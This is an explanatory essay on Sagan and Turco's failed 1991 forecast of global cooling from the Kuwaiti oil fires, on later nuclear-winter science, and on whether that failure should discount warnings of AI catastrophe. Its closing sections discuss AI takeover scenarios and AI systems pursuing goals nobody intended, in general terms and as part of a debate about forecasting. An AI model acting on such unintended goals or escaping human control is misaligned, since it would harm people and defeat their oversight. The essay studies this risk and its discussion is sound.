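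The rule also leaves out moisture. Rising dry air cools by about 10 °C per kilometre, while the air around it is typically only 6 °C cooler with each kilometre. Each extra degree of warmth therefore lifts a dry plume by about 250 metres. To climb from 1 kilometre to a tropical stratosphere at 15 kilometres, the plume must start almost 60 °C warmer than its surroundings, and much warmer still if it is narrow and mixes quickly. Simulated dry firestorms reach at most half of that. In moist air, water vapour releases heat as it condenses. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, concludes that this heat can raise a plume by several kilometres.

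The defenders are right that the Kuwaiti fires were not a test of how high a firestorm lifts its smoke, because no well fire came close to the size or intensity needed for one.

### Why these differences did not restrain the forecast

It was already known in January 1991 that burning oil wells would be small, separate fires, so NOAA and Small both expected the smoke to stay low. In 2007 Toon and colleagues agreed that one would expect smoke from such weak sources to stay in the boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. Turco, one of those colleagues, had calculated in 1991 that a significant amount would reach the upper troposphere.

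The explanation is probably that Sagan and Turco expected sunlight, rather than the heat of the fires, to lift the smoke, and expected the wells to keep replacing whatever the rain removed. On those assumptions, it hardly mattered that each fire was weak or that the total was small compared with a nuclear war.

The defenders' replies do not address everything that went wrong. Self-lofting is also part of the nuclear winter hypothesis, and the Kuwaiti fires tested it, at least for smoke that starts low. Hobbs and Radke saw some self-lofting, but it did not carry the smoke very high. The hypothesis could still be right if firestorms first lift the smoke above most of the weather. The 1991 forecast did not include that first step, so its failure counts more against Sagan and Turco's judgement than against the hypothesis.

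### Correcting the soot estimates

Hobbs and Radke also used the Kuwaiti fires to check the amount of soot in the latest nuclear-winter calculations, which Turco's group had published in 1990. Turco's group attributed about 34 percent of the soot to burning petroleum, for which they assumed an average emission factor of 6 percent. The burning wells in Kuwait had far lower emission factors, but Hobbs and Radke thought most oil fires in a nuclear war would resemble burning pools of oil. They measured emission factors of 1.6 and 2.8 percent in two pool fires in Kuwait.

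Taking the average of the two, 2.2 percent, and leaving everything else unchanged:

reduction in total soot = 34% × (1 − 2.2 ÷ 6) ≈ 22%

The correction is therefore about a fifth. Using only one of the fires gives 25 percent, and using only the other gives 18 percent. Two fires are limited evidence, but the correction could not exceed 34 percent even if burning oil produced no soot.

Rain might matter more. Early nuclear-winter studies generally assumed that half the smoke would wash out immediately, and Turco's group later cut this to between 10 and 25 percent. Returning to half, combined with the petroleum correction, would roughly halve the soot left in the air. But salt made the Kuwaiti smoke unusually easy for clouds to remove, so smoke from cities may not wash out as readily.

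The measurements of the smoke's darkness favoured the defenders of the nuclear winter hypothesis. Turco's group had assumed a single-scattering albedo of 0.6 to 0.65 for smoke from cities. Kuwait's merged plume had an albedo of 0.5 to 0.6, making it slightly blacker than the smoke they had assumed.

The danger from a large nuclear war remains. Robock and colleagues simulated 150 million tonnes of smoke in the upper troposphere and found that the world cooled by 7 to 8 °C for years. With 50 million tonnes, the cooling was still about half as great.

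### The gap in research

Research on nuclear winter had nearly stopped before Iraq lit the Kuwaiti wells, although Wikipedia's article on the subject connects a gap of more than a decade in new papers with the failed Kuwait forecasts. Robock and colleagues wrote in 2007 that they knew of no climate modelling of nuclear winter in almost 20 years, apart from their own recent work. Of the nine earlier modelling studies they list, seven appeared between 1983 and 1988, one in 1989 and the last in 1991.

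Robock and colleagues instead attribute the decline in nuclear winter research to the end of the Cold War. They add that some people in policy circles already thought the theory exaggerated or disproved, because a 1986 article had used the phrase "nuclear autumn". A 2007 companion paper by Robock and others suggests that fear of nuclear winter may have helped to end the arms race, which would have made the theory seem less urgent. Frankel, in a chapter first published by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a continuing "brain drain" of nuclear scientists and general neglect of research on the consequences of nuclear war. The Kuwait fires may have discouraged some people from returning to the subject, but they came too late to cause the decline.

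### Smoke that did reach the stratosphere

Since 2017, satellites have tracked wildfire smoke that behaved as Sagan and Turco expected Kuwait's to. Large fires in Canada that year set off thunderstorms that carried smoke into the stratosphere. Yu and colleagues showed in 2019 that sunlight on the soot then lifted the smoke further. Australia's fires of 2019–20 were a larger case. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *Uncovering the Drivers of Extreme Wildfire Plume Heights* reports that the smoke first reached as high as 16 kilometres. According to the National Academies, it then rose from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020.

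Soot made up only about 2.5 percent of the Australian smoke, compared with 15 to 20 percent of Kuwait's merged plume, yet the aircraft never found the Kuwaiti smoke above 6 kilometres. The likeliest explanation for why the Australian smoke rose higher is that it started above most of the rain and turbulence. Its rise is good evidence that self-lofting works once something else has lifted the smoke high enough.

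The wildfires also show that much of the smoke never reaches the stratosphere. The Naval Gazing essay calculates that only about 2 percent of the soot from the Australian fires got there, whereas Toon and colleagues assume that 80 percent of a city's soot survives the rain on its way up. But the essay's figure mixes two kinds of estimate. It calculates the soot at ground level from the amount of wood burned, using emission factors from 1990, and the soot in the stratosphere from the 2.5 percent share of the smoke measured in 2020. The National Academies instead compare the total smoke emitted, 7.5 million tonnes, with the total in the stratosphere, 1.1 million tonnes. Allowing for the large errors in both numbers, they estimate that 28 percent of the smoke reached the stratosphere, give or take 27.

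Even 28 percent is far below 80 percent. Defenders can fairly reply that many of the Australian fires were moving fronts that never produced a thundercloud, and that a firestorm would be more efficient. But the Academies expect some fires in a nuclear war to be weak too, especially in suburbs or where the blast has flattened buildings.

The two sides also disagree about how long smoke lasts in the stratosphere. In Robock and colleagues' simulation, the amount of smoke takes 4.6 years to fall to 37 percent of its starting value. The essay contrasts such estimates with the Canadian smoke, which lasted eight months, but the two figures are not comparable because a small plume becomes too faint to detect long before a large one would. A more informative result is that the Canadian smoke disappeared 40 percent faster than the researchers' own model had predicted, possibly because most of it was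 organic material, which chemical reactions in the stratosphere can destroy. Discover's *Nuclear Winter Researcher* reports the argument that smoke from burning cities would contain much more soot.

### Would cities burn in firestorms?

Evidence from wildfires does not settle how a city would burn, and two American weapons laboratories have reached different conclusions. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a 15-kiloton explosion and the fire that followed, then used the result to model a war between India and Pakistan with 100 such bombs. According to the Naval Gazing essay, the run designed to overestimate soot produced 3.7 million tonnes, of which about a quarter rose above 12 kilometres. In more typical runs the share was about 6 percent. The climate effect was far milder than Robock's group had found.

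Robock's group objected that Reisner had simulated a suburb of Atlanta around a country club, where there was little to burn. Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues (2020), in *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires*, add that the simulated air was dry and stable. The Los Alamos team then tried denser fuel. Four times as much fuel produced twice the soot, but 72 times as much produced only 6 times the soot because the fire ran short of oxygen, and still only about 6 percent of it rose high enough to last. These results answer the objection about fuel well, but they don't address moisture. In 16 simulations of their own, Redfern and colleagues, who include Toon, found that moisture affected the smoke's height more than wind or stability did.

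In 2020, Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory included moisture in simulations of circular fires 4 kilometres across, based on Hiroshima and Hamburg. According to the National Academies, weaker fires lifted smoke only 2 to 4 kilometres and had a negligible effect on the climate, while more intense fires put increasing amounts into the upper troposphere. When the team switched off the heat from condensation, smoke collected at 8 kilometres instead of about 15. The team deliberately chose a worst case in which all 100 bombs start firestorms. The Nagasaki bomb did not start one, and the fire there burned about a quarter of the area burned at Hiroshima.

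Simulations of the Australian fires, presented in 2026, suggest that a weak plume abruptly becomes a towering one when a fire gives off more than about 50 kilowatts per square metre. Estimates for the Hiroshima fire range from 20 to 170. Whether a burning city would produce a towering plume therefore depends heavily on how much fuel it contains.

| Place or level | Fuel per square metre of ground |
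|---|---|
| Atlanta suburb in the first Los Alamos study | 9 kg |
| US cities on average | 14–21 kg |
| Level above which firestorms can develop | 40 kg |
| US industrial districts | 44 kg |
| 50 dense US targets, according to Toon and colleagues | 120 kg |
| 50 dense Indian targets, according to Toon and colleagues | 350 kg |

The Los Alamos suburb had less fuel than an average American city, so Robock's group had a point. But the Indian figure of 350 kilograms per square metre of ground looks too high. A survey of homes in the Indian city of Kanpur, which the National Academies cite, found about 30 kilograms of fuel per square metre of floor. At that density, homes almost 12 storeys high would have to cover all the ground to reach 350 kilograms. Toon and colleagues derived their figure from population density and fuel use in rich countries. They acknowledged that fuel per person in poorer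 countries might be a third to a half as much, but did not reduce their figure to account for this.

The Naval Gazing essay raises this kind of doubt about six assumptions, multiplies the estimated errors together, and concludes that Toon's group overestimated the soot from a war between the United States and Russia by a factor of 48 to 468. This calculation wrongly treats the errors as independent. For example, an attacker with fewer warheads would probably spare the emptiest targets first, so the amount of soot would decrease more slowly than the number of warheads. Some of the essay's criticisms are still sound. It objects to a scenario with 4,400 warheads, and the largest war that the National Academies propose for future studies has 2,000.

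### Where the science stands

The best-known climate simulations do not resolve these disputes, because they start with the smoke already in the air. Robock and colleagues' 2007 simulations began this way. According to Redfern and colleagues, so do most global studies, including one by Coupe and colleagues (2019), which found that a war fought with the weapons that US–Russian treaties allow could cause nuclear winter. Such studies are good evidence that millions of tonnes of soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth severely, but they provide much less evidence about whether a war would put it there.

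The National Academies ran no models and did not endorse a figure for the cooling. They call soot emission factors "highly uncertain" and the removal of smoke by rain "a major unknown", and they say existing fire models are often inadequate for predicting how high smoke from burning cities would rise. Sagan and Turco got the same three quantities wrong in 1991. The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* describes scientists as divided, and the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the Academies want researchers to study the range of possible outcomes instead of concentrating on extreme cases.

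The Academies also found that researchers had not tested their models thoroughly enough, which is the critics' main complaint. The Academies recommended that different groups run the same scenarios and compare results, and that researchers measure emissions from real urban fires.

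## The episode as an argument against warnings of catastrophe

People soon cited the Kuwaiti fires in arguments unrelated to oil or nuclear war. In January 1992, less than three months after crews capped the last well, Zimmer wrote that many people might wonder how reliable "such apocalyptic weathermen" were, and whether to listen to them about global warming. Turco told him that climate modelling was "a self-correcting process". Critics of climate science have continued to cite the episode, and it has since been cited in the debate about AI.

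### Crichton and the climate sceptics

The best-known version of the argument is *Aliens Cause Global Warming*, a lecture that the novelist Michael Crichton gave at the California Institute of Technology in January 2003 (Crichton, 2003). He connected the search for extraterrestrial life to nuclear winter, second-hand smoke and climate change because he thought scientists had presented guesses as calculations in each case. He compared the TTAPS paper to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of communicating civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, most of them unknown. The smoke from a nuclear war, he said, likewise depends on several numbers that nobody can determine.

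Crichton gave Kuwait three sentences, calling it a "final media embarrassment" for nuclear winter. According to him, Sagan predicted on Nightline that the fires would produce a nuclear winter effect and endanger crops around the world, and stressed that this was so likely that "it should affect the war plans". Crichton concluded that "none of it happened".

His account is right about the harvests but imprecise elsewhere. Sagan spoke of South Asia and perhaps much of the Northern Hemisphere, not the whole world. The remark about war plans comes from Sagan's article with Turco. The Gulf region did become dark and cold.

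The episode also contradicts the lesson Crichton drew from nuclear winter, that with a catchy name and an aggressive media campaign "nobody will dare to criticize the science". Singer criticised Sagan's forecast on the same programme, and several research groups disagreed with it within days. Crichton also told his audience that consensus has no place in science and that great scientists break with it, but in 1991 Sagan broke with a consensus that was right. *Crichton's 'Aliens Cause Global Warming'*, a reply on Skeptical Science, a website that defends climate science, objects that his account of consensus relies on a "largely incorrect view of the scientific process".

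*Saddam Hussein's Climate Experiment*, a 2018 conservative commentary in American Thinker, goes further, saying the fires "falsified" the TTAPS scenario. It ends by asking whether readers have more faith in American engineers or "Internationalist scientists". The fires tested only part of the TTAPS scenario, because oil wells don't burn the way cities do.

The episode is weak evidence against climate science because the climate modellers mostly got Kuwait right. John Houghton of the Met Office told Nature before the war that he saw no major climate problem. He also chaired the working group that assessed the science of global warming for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. For anyone who judges forecasters by their record on Kuwait, his forecast is a reason to trust him more about warming.

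### Failed doomsdays and AI

A more general argument appeared in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum whose members often discuss the dangers of AI. *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a post by a blogger called taw, was about climate science rather than AI. Taw asked which reference class, or group of past cases, to use in estimating whether climate scientists are right. Taw argued that their findings deserve great trust if they are classed as "mainstream science", but are almost certainly wrong if they are classed as "science-y Doomsday predictors", because not one such prediction had come true. When a reader questioned the inclusion of nuclear winter among the failures, taw cited Kuwait, where the cooling was far smaller than predicted.

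Explicit uses of Kuwait against warnings about AI are hard to find. The clearest is Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), which does not name Sagan. Landau-Taylor mentions that the oil fires "did not produce the predicted lofting effect" as one sign that nuclear-winter models have done badly. He places nuclear winter in a series of fears that runs from aerial bombing through overpopulation to AI. In each case, he argues, thinkers establish that a catastrophe is possible in principle and then leap to the claim that it is coming soon. Kuwait is a small part of this argument. He also accepts that each prediction needs judging on its technical merits, a more modest conclusion than taw's.

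Writers on AI more often cite failed predictions of doom in general. Reason (2023) reports that the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the twentieth century. The economist Jeffrey Miron, in *Will AI Destroy the World?*, cites a 1946 warning from Einstein's committee of atomic scientists that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization". Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, wrote of the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". Nuclear winter can also support warnings about AI. *Today's AI Threat*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recommends it as a model for AI risk because its effects would spread through global systems in uncertain and complex ways.

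### The argument in full

Applied to AI, the argument from Kuwait has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An eminent scientist used models to forecast a catastrophe.
2. The forecast failed badly.
3. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe rest on models that researchers have tested even less.
4. People should therefore discount those forecasts heavily.

The first premise is sound. Sagan was not a specialist in smoke, but Turco, Crutzen and Birks were leading researchers on the subject, and all three expected serious harm far from the Gulf.

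The second is equally strong. Birks's figures overstated the soot in the air by a factor of roughly 60.

The third premise is mostly right too. According to Zimmer, Turco's figures for smoke production and self-lofting came from small experimental fires, so they had at least some basis in measurement. By contrast, nobody has observed an AI far more capable than people in every field. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a study of possible reference classes, calls such a system "in a real sense unprecedented". *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues against relying on numerical estimates of the danger and points out that researchers disagree about them.

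An untested model, however, may be wrong in either direction. NOAA badly underestimated how dark it would be under the Kuwaiti smoke. To justify heavily discounting untested forecasts of catastrophe, a critic has to show that they are usually exaggerated, and one example is not enough to show that.

### Counting the failures

People remember Sagan's forecast because it failed. A failure rate also requires the cases that did not fail:

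failure rate = failed warnings ÷ all warnings

The lists of false alarms supply only the numerator of this fraction. In the LessWrong thread, the economist Robin Hanson suggested collecting past disputes, recording the predictions made with each style of reasoning, and checking statistically which style had done best. Such a comparison would be a much better basis for the argument than a list of famous mistakes.

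Some of the warnings listed as failures were also followed by real disasters. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes AI as the latest in a series of panics that have all proved wrong. One of its examples is a pundit's 2019 warning that a new pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people. Covid-19 began within about a year and, by CSIS's own figure, killed 7 million in three years. The pundit overstated the toll, but someone who had dismissed the warning would have made a worse mistake. In a similar case from Landau-Taylor's history, British politicians warned in 1932 that bombing would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Civilisation survived, but the war killed about 7 percent of Europe's population.

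Ozone loss is the best example of a danger that models understated. Zimmer writes that simulations of it in the 1970s were "wildly inaccurate", though the principle behind them was right. In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole over Antarctica that the models had not predicted. Crutzen, who made the most extreme forecast about Kuwait, later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone. Another of the winners, Sherwood Rowland, had said in 1991 that the consensus was against worldwide effects from the oil fires. A rule that discounted every alarming forecast would have been right about Crutzen's Kuwait forecast but wrong about the danger to ozone.

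Warnings can also look false because people acted on them. Landau-Taylor counts industrial pollution among the doomsdays that never came, but notes that wealthy countries required factories to clean up their waste. Sagan's forecast did not fail for this reason. Crews put out the fires sooner than some early estimates of up to three years, but aircraft measurements in May and June, when most of the wells were still burning, had already shown that the smoke stayed low.

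A record of "zero percent" is even weaker evidence against forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. taw replied that most of the predictions on such lists were of famines and shortages, which people would have survived. That is a fair answer, and it applies to Sagan's forecast. Another commenter added that if very large disasters were likely, there should have been more medium-sized ones. This is reasonable for wars and epidemics, which vary widely in size, but it is less clear that an AI takeover would have smaller versions.

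Even with a complete list, people could dispute which cases belong on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the danger of AI, called such disputes "reference class tennis" and preferred to examine the causes in the case itself. taw answered that people are very bad at this and that even a poor reference class does better. Sagan's forecast supports taw's view to some extent, since it was a detailed causal argument that went wrong at several steps. But choosing a class is also hard. Freitas-Groff's classes gave probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

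### Disagreement among experts

In January 1991 a newspaper reader who knew nothing about soot could still have learned that other modellers disagreed with Sagan. This suggests a narrower rule than the one critics draw, which is that an alarming forecast warrants wariness when most specialists reject it. One of taw's critics made much the same point about overpopulation and peak oil, which the media took seriously without a scientific consensus behind them.

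Warnings about AI have broader support than Sagan's forecast had. Miron, who is sceptical of them, lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among those who are worried, and notes that hundreds of researchers and executives signed a 2023 statement that put the risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But signing such a statement is not the same as forecasting a catastrophe, and other specialists disagree. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, denies that Anthropic and OpenAI can build a superintelligent system. Disagreement among experts is a reason to be uncertain about the warnings, but it does not justify dismissing them.

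### Warnings that keep failing

Some critics of AI warnings rely more on a series of failed warnings than on any single one. Scott Alexander answers them in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. He imagines a doctor who warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may be unsafe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning at 250 mg and at 500 mg, and the patient is fine both times. The patient stops listening, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander thinks critics of AI safety reason like the patient when they point out that earlier, smaller models were harmless.

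The argument applies only where the risk grows and must eventually reach a dangerous level. Alexander contrasts the drug with a pundit who predicts before every election that one party will abolish democracy. Trust in the pundit should fall with each safe election, and faster the more confident the predictions were. Suppose someone initially thinks the pundit and a friend who sees almost no danger are equally likely to be right. After three safe elections, the probability that the pundit is right falls only to 48.5 percent if the pundit gave a 2 percent chance each time, but to about 0.1 percent if the pundit gave 90 percent.

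Sceptics could object that the drug example assumes AI will become dangerous at some point, which they deny. Alexander replies that it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still could not hack important systems or help terrorists. That is plausible, but it supports a forecast of serious harm much better than a forecast of extinction. People may also learn from each generation of AI how to control the next, so the risk need not keep rising.

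Critics also worry that someone who reasons this way never has to admit a mistake, which is true only if the forecaster refuses to give dates. A forecaster who is 90 percent sure of a disaster within ten years, and thinks each year equally likely, should still be 89 percent sure after one quiet year but only 47 percent sure after nine.

None of this helps Sagan much. He forecast what would happen if hundreds of wells burned for months, as they then did, rather than warning about a threshold somewhere on a rising scale. "Seems to be in the cards" also suggests a fairly high probability, so his credibility on such questions should have dropped sharply.

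### The case for acting anyway

Sagan and Turco had a different defence available, because they had argued that governments should prepare even for unlikely disasters if the consequences are grave. Put as a rule, a precaution is worth taking when:

probability of disaster × size of the loss > cost of the precaution

Sagan and Turco were right to ask that neither side set fire to large amounts of oil, even though their forecast was wrong. Even a 1 percent chance that 300 million people would starve amounts to 3 million expected deaths, and their request was modest by comparison. The damage to Kuwait alone was reason enough for it.

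But the rule works only if there is some reason to believe the probability. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* notes that governments do not worry much about an alien invasion, whatever the possible loss. The burden of acting matters too. A small chance of disaster may justify testing AI systems before release, but halting their development would require much better evidence. The formula also leaves out the harm done by false alarms. Twelve years after the fires, Crichton cited Sagan's warning to try to persuade people to ignore a different one.

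### How far one failure should spread

How much Kuwait should lower trust in another forecast depends on what the two have in common. Take an invented example. A forecaster predicts a flood in one valley, using a rainfall model that is 80 percent likely to be sound. Forecasts from a sound model come true 90 percent of the time, and forecasts from an unsound one 20 percent. The flood does not come, so:

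chance that the model is sound = (0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 1/3

This failure lowers the chance that a forecast from the same model for another valley will come true from 76 percent to 43 percent. It does not change the chance that a forecast by other people, with another model and other assumptions, is right.

The Kuwait forecast is relevant to nuclear winter because the same researchers made similar assumptions about soot, sunlight and rain in both cases. Forecasts about AI involve different people and don't depend on that physics, but researchers who fear an outcome may, in either field, choose the more alarming number at each uncertain step. Kuwait is some evidence that this happens, and it justifies giving AI warnings slightly less weight. Reducing their weight further would require evidence from the AI forecasters' own records. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*,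 for example, examines Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts about technology and advises readers not to defer to him more than to other thoughtful people who have studied the subject for a long time.

### Checking a forecast about AI

The Kuwait forecast was unusually easy to check, and the outcome was clear within months of the mass ignition. Warnings about AI take longer to check. Newport reports that several Anthropic employees said online that the kinds of AI they are building could kill billions of people within the next few years. According to Miron, Hinton estimates a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction within thirty years. People will have to decide what to do about such warnings long before those periods end.

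*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) describes the usual argument for AI catastrophe as a chain in which AI improves itself rapidly, becomes far more capable than people, and has goals that prove lethal to them. Researchers can already measure whether AI speeds up AI research and whether existing systems pursue goals that nobody intended. They cannot safely test whether people could control a system much more capable than themselves. The Kuwaiti fires show why testing a substitute may not be enough. Turco had data from small fires, but oil burned far more cleanly at the wellheads than he expected. Results from today's AI may be just as poor a guide to much stronger systems, and could make the danger look either larger or smaller than it is.

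Some AI forecasters do better than Sagan by stating probabilities, which he did not. The Anthropic employees' "could", as Newport reports it, is as vague as anything Sagan said, but Hinton's estimate has a number and a date. His estimate would still be hard to refute. Suppose someone considers two views equally likely, one that the risk of catastrophe over thirty years is 15 percent and the other that it is 0.1 percent. If thirty years pass without a catastrophe, the probability of the first view falls only from 50 to 46 percent.

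Forecasts of earlier steps are easier to score. In a note that Landau-Taylor quotes, the *AI 2027* researchers said that when they published the scenario, their median dates for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people in all areas) ranged from 2028 to 2032. If no such system exists by the late 2030s, that will count against their judgement far more than anything that happened in Kuwait.
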